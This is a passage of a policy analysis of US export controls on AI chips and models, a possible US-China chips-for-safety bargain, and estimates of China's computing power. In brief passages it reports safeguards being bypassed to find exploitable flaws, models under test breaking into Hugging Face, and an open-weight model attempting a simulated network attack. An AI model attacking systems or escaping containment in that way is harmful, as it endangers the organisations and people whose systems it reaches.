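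The threat of sabotage can deter a country from seeking dominance in AI, because a country that does not seek it has less reason to expect sabotage. The threat also works without a signed agreement. But each government has to judge from the outside how close its rival is to superintelligence, and a mistake could start a war. Agreed limits on compute would make that judgement easier, because an undeclared cluster or a training run above the limit would be a clear warning.

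Having most of the world's AI chips need not give a country the stronger bargaining position, because the side that is behind may be more willing to take risks. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Lisa Thiergart describe a hypothetical case in which the United States holds about 80% of the chips and an American company builds a system able to do almost all remote work. China threatens war unless American development slows, and the United States agrees. China then monitors American data centres, while the United States does little monitoring of China because China has so few chips. In return for its restraint, China might also get older American models or a share of the economic gains.

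### Objections to linking chips and safety

The Carnegie Endowment argued in May 2026 that Washington should reject any deal to ease chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, calling such a grand bargain "neither realistic nor desirable". China had already begun to invest more in AI safety without one. Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said its results resembled those of his company. A government that fears these risks has its own reasons to take precautions, so Washington might ease chip controls in return for measures that China would have adopted anyway.

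Trading chips for safety measures could also make both countries less safe. Beijing would have a reason to hold back precautions it would otherwise take, so that it could trade them later. Washington would have a similar reason to save its own safety commitments for the negotiations.

Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, is more worried that a trade dispute will stop the safety talks. She wants negotiators to keep those talks separate from the rest of the economic contest: "Existential risks can't become bargaining chips." She would consider the talks a success if each government understood what the other feared about AI and what it was doing about it. A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster had already warned that safety talks could be another attempt to contain China. Chinese experts quoted by Qi saw containment as the motive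 of both American camps, the one that wants to slow AI down and the one that doesn't. An American negotiator who opened by threatening to hold China back would confirm their suspicions.

Events in autumn 2026 suggested how chip disputes can intrude on AI talks. In September, a report about the American subsidiary of a blacklisted Chinese server maker added to the uncertainty around the planned talks, according to *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026). In November, BIS issued its remote-access rule two days before President Trump landed in Shenzhen. If chips and safety had been part of one bargain, Beijing could have treated the rule as bad faith on both. MacCarthy, writing days before the rule, expected Washington to tighten its controls and the safety dialogue to survive, which is easier to imagine when the two are separate.

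History gives limited reason to expect a large bargain to succeed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares plans for international control of superintelligence with the failed 1940s plans for international control of atomic energy, and finds some of the same obstacles. It suggests that governments might do better to steer AI development than to restrict it, starting by bringing more Chinese experts into existing safety forums.

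The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* notes that Washington and Moscow signed their first agreements on crisis communication and nuclear testing nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Chinese leaders have had no comparable scare over AI, and the Council thinks they are much less likely to accept limits on its development. The superpowers did not freeze their numbers of missile launchers until 1972. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), Mark Beall recalls that when he mentioned this slow progress towards nuclear coordination to a counterpart in Beijing, the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

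Another objection is that the United States does not need a deal. *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle 2026) argues that people who expect China to win if American companies slow down have misread Beijing's capabilities. If so, Washington could slow its own companies without offering China anything. Scher and colleagues are less confident, estimating that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The two views conflict less over a short slowdown than over a long one, since the American lead, whatever its size, would not last through a halt of decades.

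### Replies and the scope of a deal

Advocates of joint talks can reply that both governments already treat chips and AI rules as connected. In Washington, the Treasury works on both. Its secretary, Scott Bessent, has named weaponised AI and runaway AI as risks for the two presidents to discuss. According to Rhodium Group, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the remote-access rule. Holding separate meetings would not hide this connection from Chinese negotiators.

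The two governments also don't need to trust each other before making a deal. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that pacing requires mutual self-interest rather than trust. Arms control has often worked this way, with inspections partly replacing trust. A linked deal depends heavily on whether inspectors could check how a country uses its chips, which is a technical question.

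The Carnegie Endowment's objection also applies more to some commitments than to others. A promise to take safety more seriously is easy to make and hard to measure, so it would be a poor exchange for chips. A compute limit applies to the chips themselves, so the supplier can require them to stay in monitored buildings and can stop further deliveries if inspectors find a banned training run. Washington would then be exchanging chips for supervision of how China uses them, which Beijing would find harder to quietly withdraw after making the deal.

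Even so, many useful agreements don't require offering chips in return. Both countries gain from a hotline, warnings about escaped models, and shared tests for biological risks, regardless of which has more compute. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thinks a sweeping agreement to slow AI is unlikely but sees an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. Scher and colleagues, who want the most ambitious bargain, also would introduce compute limits only after such confidence-building measures.

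Pacing is different because it changes how powerful each country expects to become. Beijing is unlikely to accept a limit on its AI development without asking how many chips it would have under that limit, and Washington would find it hard to answer without reconsidering its chip controls. Negotiators who reach that point would be wise to keep the hotline and the safety exchanges out of the bargain, so that a dispute over chips cannot end them.

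## How chip export law came to govern cloud services and AI models

Chips are harder to keep out of AI talks because chip policy now covers more than chips. In October 2022 the US government restricted shipments of processors and chipmaking machines. Four years later it was also deciding how much computing power Chinese companies could rent in Malaysia. For 18 days in June 2026 it required a licence before any foreigner could use two American AI models. Most of these extensions closed a gap that the previous rule had left, but the rule on AI models had a different origin.

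### Chips designed to fit the 2022 rule

BIS gave mainly military reasons for the October 2022 controls. It said China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design and test weapons, including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to run AI systems that monitored its citizens. BIS was concerned about what Chinese organisations could do with computing power, and restricting chips was the easiest way to limit it. Any other way of getting the same computing power would therefore defeat the purpose of the controls.

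The 2022 rule restricted chips that both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of the controls by the think tank CSIS, identifies two mistakes in the rule. Manufacturers could get round the limit on data exchange by understating how fast a chip exchanged data, or by selling chips whose exchange speed the buyer could adjust later. BIS also underestimated how much a developer could do by connecting large numbers of weaker chips.

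The October 2023 revision dropped the speed of data exchange as a test and relied on the TPP and performance-density limits instead, according to Access Partnership's *Biden Administration expands semiconductor export restrictions*. It also added controls on chipmaking equipment. A month earlier, Huawei had released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China, much more advanced than the 14 to 16 nanometres at which the controls were supposed to hold Chinese factories.

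None of this affected a Chinese company that used chips abroad over the internet. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* notes that iFlytek, a blacklisted Chinese AI company, was renting access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties. Renting was legal because the chips stayed where they were, so BIS did not consider it an export. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export controls, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

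### The AI Diffusion Framework

In January 2025 BIS tried to control how much computing power built up outside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) combined new chip controls with the first American export controls on AI model weights. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, describe its three tiers of countries:

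- Eighteen close allies had preferential access to chips.
- Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, faced near-total restriction.
- All other countries had caps on the computing power they could import.

The caps would have limited renting indirectly, since data centres in a country with few chips have few to spare for Chinese tenants.

The control on weights dealt with another route, in which a company could train a model on chips in a friendly country and then send the finished model to China as a file. The recipient would get much of the benefit of the chips. BIS therefore required licences to export the weights of closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. That is ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The control covered only copies of the weights, so foreigners could still use the same models through a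 website without a licence.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the framework, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. Commerce said it "would have stifled American innovation", and allies in the middle tier had also objected to it. The administration had no replacement ready, so Chinese companies could keep renting AI chips.

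Some members of Congress evidently thought that BIS's powers were insufficient or at least unclear, and they sponsored bills to expand or clarify those powers. On 12 January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled technology through the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Two Republican and two Democratic senators backed a Senate version. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* describes an earlier bill that would have given BIS authority over exports of AI systems themselves, and warns that such laws could also hold back AI development in the United States. In June 2026, with the remote-access bill still pending, the Commerce Department claimed authority over both remote access and exports of AI systems.

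### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring foreign persons anywhere in the world from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. The restriction included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It couldn't separate foreign users from Americans that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

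The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department had regularly sent such letters to chip and equipment makers about particular Chinese customers, often before issuing a public rule, but had never used one this broadly.

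The reported reason was cybersecurity. A US company had told officials that researchers could get past the model's safeguards and use it to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them, according to press accounts summarised in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic disputed the danger, saying that the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them too.

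The letter cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a rule on exports that could end up with military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown identify three departures from earlier practice:

- Commerce appeared to treat the model itself as controlled technology, where the Diffusion Framework had covered only weights.
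- It treated use of a model over the internet as an export, contrary to BIS's published advice on cloud software.
- It used a rule about particular countries to justify a worldwide restriction.

The lawyers thought the models' reported abilities provided a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but they had doubts about using that worry to restrict every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority.

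A second letter, on 26 June, exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and international access to Fable 5 returned the next day with tighter safeguards. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the June action and that the law did not require them to. By contrast, four departments review an ordinary Entity List application.

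Commerce would have had the same worry about what foreigners could do with Fable 5 even if no American chip had ever reached China, so the letter did not close a gap in the chip controls and is weak evidence that they must keep expanding. It does show that the powers the government had been using to control chips were the quickest ones available when officials wanted to stop a model.

### The remote-access rule

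In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) returned to the problem of rented chips with a new rule. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls the restriction "a logical extension of existing controls", since a Chinese company that needed a licence to buy a chip had still been free to rent one. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had exploited such loopholes "for years".

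BIS made the licence for a chip depend on who would use it, rather than simply declaring cloud computing an export. Anyone who exports or re-exports an AI chip, or transfers one within a foreign country, now needs a licence if they know it is going to a data centre that will supply "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies based in China or the other places under the strictest chip controls, and their foreign subsidiaries. Wiley conclude that this narrows BIS's earlier position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it.

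"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. The main provisions are:

- **Linked sites:** Data centres that share work and data over a network count as one.
- **Changes of use:** A data centre may need a licence for a new Chinese customer even if its chips arrived years earlier.
- **Foreign servers:** An American chip remains covered after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server, however small its share of the value.
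- **Existing customers:** A data centre that was already above the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise it faces "future export restrictions".
- **Recommendation systems:** Online shops and social media companies need no licence for commercial systems that choose what to show their users.

BIS will decide these licences case by case, so the rule doesn't ban Chinese tenants outright. It may still cause trouble over past rentals, because BIS made what Morrison Foerster call "contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centres that served Chinese companies before the rule.

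The rule also requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt from the licence requirement if the exporter reports the transactions. An American cloud company can therefore keep bringing chips into Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor must apply for one. The exemption favours operators that Washington can regulate directly, but it also gives American companies a commercial advantage.

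Chip manufacturing left another gap, because a foundry may struggle to tell what an advanced chip is for, especially if the customer is a little-known design company. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips. They could overcome the presumption if BIS had approved the designer or the packaging company, or if the designer met criteria for an "authorized" status. The November rule removes some of these options for designers in places where American AI chips need a licence, which now include Singapore. A Chinese company will probably find it harder to order chips from a foreign foundry through a design firm there.

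The repeal of most of the AI Diffusion Framework removed its control on model weights. This left the US government with a published threshold for renting chips but no general export control on AI models. Five months earlier, it had stopped foreigners from using two AI models.

### A Malaysian data centre with a Chinese tenant

Suppose that a Malaysian-owned company runs a data centre in Johor with 2,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips and rents some of them to a Chinese internet company. Each B200 has a TPP of 36,000, so the largest number the tenant can use without a licence is:

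12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = 333 chips, rounded down

The limit is 758 for the weaker H200, which has a TPP of 15,824. The table shows how the rule would apply to several arrangements for B200s.

| Chips rented to the Chinese tenant | TPP | Licence needed under the data-centre rule? |
|---|---|---|
| 300 at one site | 10.8 million | No |
| 400 at one site | 14.4 million | Yes |
| 200 at each of two linked sites | 14.4 million | Yes |
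| 200 at each of two unconnected sites | 7.2 million per site | No |
| 400 at one site, only for recommending products | 14.4 million | No |

If the tenant wanted to increase from 300 chips to 400 in January 2027, the Malaysian company would need a licence first, even though the chips were already in Johor. Signing the contract through a subsidiary in Singapore would not avoid the licence requirement. If the tenant already had 400 chips when the rule came out, the company would have until 17 February to comply.

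The Malaysian company would also need a licence for any new AI chips it imported, even to serve a local bank. An American-owned data centre next door would not need one, but would face the same limit on its Chinese tenants.

A tenant just below the threshold would have about 12 million TPP, or 750,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If training used 40% of that, a reasonable assumption, the tenant could perform the 4 × 10^24 operations behind DeepSeek's R1 model in about five months, but would need more than ten years to reach the 10^26 operations specified in the Diffusion Framework. The threshold therefore allows ordinary business use and the training of fairly capable models, but not the training of frontier models.

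A tenant could try to get more computing power by renting from several unconnected data centres. Training one large model this way would be difficult, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and sites that did so would probably count as linked. Running a finished model would be much easier, since different data centres can answer different users. If Chinese companies adopt this approach, BIS may have to count chips by tenant as well as by site.

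Data centres inside the United States are another gap. A chip that never leaves the country has not been exported, so the rule seems not to cover a Chinese company that rents it there. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, the Remote Access Security Act is meant to clarify that BIS can control some foreign access to computing power in the United States.

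### Could the controls have stopped at the chip?

From May 2025 to November 2026, Washington largely left chip rental alone, and Chinese laboratories trained models on rented chips that they could not freely import. A government that wants to limit the capabilities of Chinese AI can't ignore this for long, because a chip rented abroad performs the same calculations as one in Beijing. It might accept rental if it only wanted to keep American hardware out of Chinese military buildings.

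But the same reasoning could justify much broader controls. Using an American model also gives a Chinese company some of the benefit of American chips, and so does training on that model's outputs. If every such benefit required a licence, export law would cover most of the AI industry's foreign business. In November, BIS chose much narrower controls that exempted recommendation systems, allowed small rentals and did not restrict access to American models. The chip controls had to cover rented computing power to achieve their purpose, but how much further they go depends on what the government thinks the extra security is worth.

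### AI licensing without an AI law

Some critics think export law has already given the United States a licensing system for AI models that Congress never voted for. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step creates one. He starts with the withdrawal of Anthropic's models. On 26 June 2026 OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. In early August the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for testing frontier models but declined to publish it.

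*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion in June, so the complaint isn't limited to the president's opponents.

The US government denies that it approves AI model releases. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which called for the voluntary framework, states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing of new AI models. In July CNBC reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official responded that the White House did not provide approvals for private companies' AI releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of the CNBC report.

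The denial may be legally correct, since neither the order nor any published rule requires an American company to get permission before releasing a model at home. But after Anthropic lost two products in an evening, other companies had a strong reason to treat a government request as an instruction. Conner is probably right about the pressure, although the public evidence consists of one forced withdrawal, one delayed release and press reports about who receives new models.

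"Licensing" may be the wrong word for this system, since a company applying for a licence can usually find out what standard it has to meet. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that, because the framework was still secret, it was unclear which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments. A critic in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but calls this system "arbitrary" and suspects that the administration was punishing Anthropic for their dispute over military use of its models.

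The executive order could still lead to a more orderly system. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the section saying the order does not create mandatory licensing also provides for a government benchmark to measure when a model has become dangerous. A mandatory licensing system would also need such a benchmark.

The November rule is closer to ordinary licensing, with a published threshold and a public comment period. It applies to computing power and mainly affects Chinese companies. But for them it works partly as AI regulation, because BIS can decide whether they may rent enough American chips outside China to train a large model.

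### What export law cannot do

Export law is a poor substitute for an AI safety law because it regulates who receives a technology. The June letter restricted only foreigners, and Americans lost access because Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in time. If it could have, an American criminal could have kept using the technique that worried the government.

Export law also doesn't cover what companies do with their own models in their own laboratories. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested at OpenAI, and no foreign customer was involved. Woodward and Rogoyski cite that attack to argue that much of the near-term danger comes from how companies deploy and contain their models.

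BIS can attach conditions to an export licence, as it did with the H200, but it can't use export law to set the tests that every American developer must pass. The June letter gave Anthropic no standard for how resistant to misuse a model had to be. The company argued that no developer could yet make a model completely resistant, and that recalling models over such a narrow weakness would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry if the government applied the same standard to everyone. A safety regulator with published standards would have had to answer that argument. Just Security suggests that unless the government considers broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have no alternative to private, one-off directives.

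The public has little say in these decisions. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from most of the procedures that other agencies follow, including advance notice of new rules and the usual form of judicial review. BIS often asks for comments anyway, but the November rule took effect before anyone could send one, and a private letter gives the public nothing to comment on. When members of Congress wrote to the Commerce Department on 18 June with questions about its new use of export controls, they based their understanding of the private letter on "publicly available accounts" and conversations with experts (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

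Export controls are also weak against models that anyone can download. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its open-weight Kimi K3 about two weeks after Fable 5 returned. Woodward and Rogoyski describe tests by the British and American governments in which K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts. The strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. Withholding American models therefore denies foreign attackers a better tool only while those models outperform open-weight ones.

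Conner and Anthropic both want Congress to provide a proper legal process for blocking dangerous models. Conner would give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic asked for a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a law could deal with another case like Fable 5 without using export controls. BIS would still have to decide how many American chips a Chinese company may rent in Johor.

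## Do the controls keep China short of computing power?

BIS's power over a Chinese company renting chips in Johor depends on how much computing power that company can get elsewhere. China makes only a small fraction of the world's AI chips, but Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, own chips they imported legally, and obtain others in violation of the controls. Counting all of these, analysts estimate that the US has roughly six to nine times as much computing power as China, a much smaller gap than in chip production. The American lead in AI models is smaller, probably less than a year.

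### Production and access

Analysts compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. They usually divide the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. Like TPP, this measures arithmetic speed and ignores memory and software.

The gap is widest in new production. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million, about 25 times as many. The Institute for Progress put the American advantage in chips made in 2026 at 21 to 49 times, assuming no exports to China and no smuggling.

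Estimates of the compute that each side can actually use are much closer together. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution estimated in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026) that the United States has roughly seven times China's capacity. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) used a ratio of nine to one. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. That range is wide enough that the two ratios hardly conflict.

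Foreign chips account for much of the difference between the production gap and the access gap. The controls have therefore done more to limit what China can make than what it can use.

### Rhodium's two scenarios

In December 2026 Rhodium Group projected the compute gap to 2030 under two American policies. It compared all the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent.

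Under the transactional policy, President Trump lets Chinese companies keep renting American chips, but only through large American cloud companies. Under robust enforcement, Washington restricts remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Rhodium modelled each policy twice, once with a weak expansion of Chinese chip production and once with a strong one.

| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, weak Chinese production | Gap in 2030, strong Chinese production |
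|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7x | 5x | 3x |
| Robust enforcement | 12x | 17x | 5x |

Rhodium estimates that enforcement would widen the 2027 gap from 6x to 12x. If the American total stayed the same, restricted sources would be supplying half of the compute Chinese firms would have without enforcement. Enforcement can't remove smuggled chips already in China, so most of the immediate effect would have to come from ending rentals and stopping new deliveries.

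By 2030, Chinese production matters about as much as American policy. The gap is 5x both when Chinese production expands strongly under strict enforcement and when it expands weakly under the transactional policy. The 12x figure also assumes that enforcement works, but it often hasn't worked.

The H200 licences let China buy better chips. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) calculated that the change in policy cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled Nvidia chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. The effect also depends on how many chips China buys. According to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

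### Converting the gap into time

Amodei's argument for slowing down depends on months of lead, so the ratios need converting. Suppose that compute on both sides grows by the same factor each year. China then reaches today's American level after

lag in years = ln(gap) ÷ ln(annual growth factor)

If compute grows fourfold a year, a 6x gap is a lag of ln(6) ÷ ln(4) = 1.29 years, or about 15.5 months. A 12x gap is a lag of about 21.5 months. Each doubling of the gap adds six months, because compute that grows fourfold in a year doubles in half a year.

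The fourfold figure describes growth in the compute used to train individual models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that this compute had grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010 for the most notable models. The total supply of chips has grown more slowly. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Rhodium's ratios compare total supplies, so the slower rate probably suits them better. The table shows results at both rates, to the nearest half month.

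| Compute gap | Lag with fourfold growth | Lag with 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 9.5 months | 14.5 months |
| 5x | 14 months | 21 months |
| 6x | 15.5 months | 23.5 months |
| 12x | 21.5 months | 32.5 months |
| 17x | 24.5 months | 37 months |

In 2030, with fourfold growth, robust enforcement would be worth about ten and a half months more than the transactional policy if Chinese production stayed weak, but less than five months more if production expanded strongly.

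The formula assumes equal growth, but the gap in Rhodium's scenarios widens or narrows, so the real time to catch up would be longer or shorter. The formula also leaves out distillation, improvements in training efficiency, and how companies use their chips. A country that devotes most of its compute to answering customers' questions has less for research than its total suggests.

### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

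Comparing individual data centres gives a rough check on the formula. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to measure the rooftop cooling equipment at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They estimated how much heat the equipment could remove, and from that how much power the servers could draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts, and three appeared to be running.

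Cottier and Bye then used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside, allowing four months between sale and installation. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Their 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, and even the top of that range is about 12% of Colossus 2.

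Horinger reached this size in August 2026. According to Epoch AI's figures on the largest data centres, the world's largest site had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, so Horinger was two years behind. The record has doubled every seven months since then. At that rate, a site with one-fourteenth of the leader's capacity should be about 27 months behind, which is reasonably close to the two-year gap.

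The gap is likely to grow. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, less than double the August 2026 figure. At its recent pace, the record would grow almost sixfold over the same period. Two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger than Horinger, but Cottier and Bye found none close to Colossus 2 in size.

China has plenty of buildings and electricity for more AI chips. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, counted more than 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity in China and 56 gigawatts in the United States. These totals include data centres that do no AI work, but the US has only 2.3 times China's capacity, and its lead in computing power is so much larger that China must be short mainly of chips.

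Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes China's shortage of computing power to limited capital as well as export controls. Alibaba planned to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Chinese companies would probably have less computing power than American ones even if they could buy any chip they wanted.

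### Huawei's memory bottleneck

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips in 2025 and will produce about 5.9 million in 2026. The difference in computing power is much larger than the difference in chip counts because each Nvidia chip is far more powerful. Huawei's Ascend 950 has about half the arithmetic performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

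CNAS's estimates of Huawei's AI chip output in 2026 average 390,000 H200-equivalents, less than half of Epoch AI's figure. Epoch AI counts in H100-equivalents, but the two chips have the same arithmetic speed, so the choice of unit should not account for the gap. By either estimate, Huawei's output is below 4% of Nvidia's.

High-bandwidth memory is the main limit on production, as Epoch AI's breakdown of the 1.5 million chips shows.

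| Ascend chip, 2026 | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that Chinese firms can supply |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Only 16% of these chips use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory before the United States restricted it in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimate for smuggled memory is highly speculative.

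If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Chinese memory makers are expanding quickly, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory would grow from 2.7 times to 9 times over the same period, because TSMC can make much denser chips than Huawei's Chinese foundry. Multiplying the two gives a total gap of about 200 times in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. By 2028, Huawei's weak processors would be holding it back almost as much as the memory shortage.

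Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory. That is only 12% to 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. These figures aren't directly comparable with Rhodium's scenarios, because other Chinese companies also make AI chips and Nvidia sells to the whole world. But they suggest that Rhodium's strong expansion scenario, in which the gap falls to 5x even under strict enforcement, would be hard to achieve.

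Huawei may do better than this. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) notes that Huawei presented a faster schedule for its next chips in September. Huawei also compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them, and plans systems of up to 8,192 chips by the end of 2026 and 15,488 by the end of 2027. Epoch AI considers building these large systems Huawei's most competitive area, but Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge how well they perform.

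### What Chinese companies can do with Ascend chips

DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI reports that Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Part of the problem is that CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software, is years less mature.

Running finished models on Chinese chips has gone better. In 2025, Patel and colleagues found that DeepSeek still processed most of its traffic on Western hardware. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Running a model depends heavily on memory bandwidth, so DeepSeek did not need Huawei's chips to match the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's. At Epoch AI's assumed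 prices of $20,000 for the better version of the 950 and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, the two chips offer the same bandwidth per dollar.

Some Chinese companies also report training on domestic chips. Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic processors. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. The production figures don't support a Huawei executive's claim in August 2025, reported in Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, that China's chip companies had largely overcome the American curbs. But even limited production of Huawei's Ascend chips eases the shortage, because Chinese laboratories can use them to run models and save their Nvidia chips for training.

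### Diverted and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China in breach of the controls by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of all the compute in China. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, so fairly direct evidence supports the low end. The rest is an allowance for undetected diversion.

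Trade records also point to large-scale diversion. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) argues that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China, nearly nine times the power used by the AI servers at Horinger. It finds at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. Nanos, Patel and Sherman work for SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the chip supply chain. They acknowledge that customs records never match exactly and that the server category includes ordinary machines, but they infer from the average price of $350,000 to $450,000 per server that many were AI servers.

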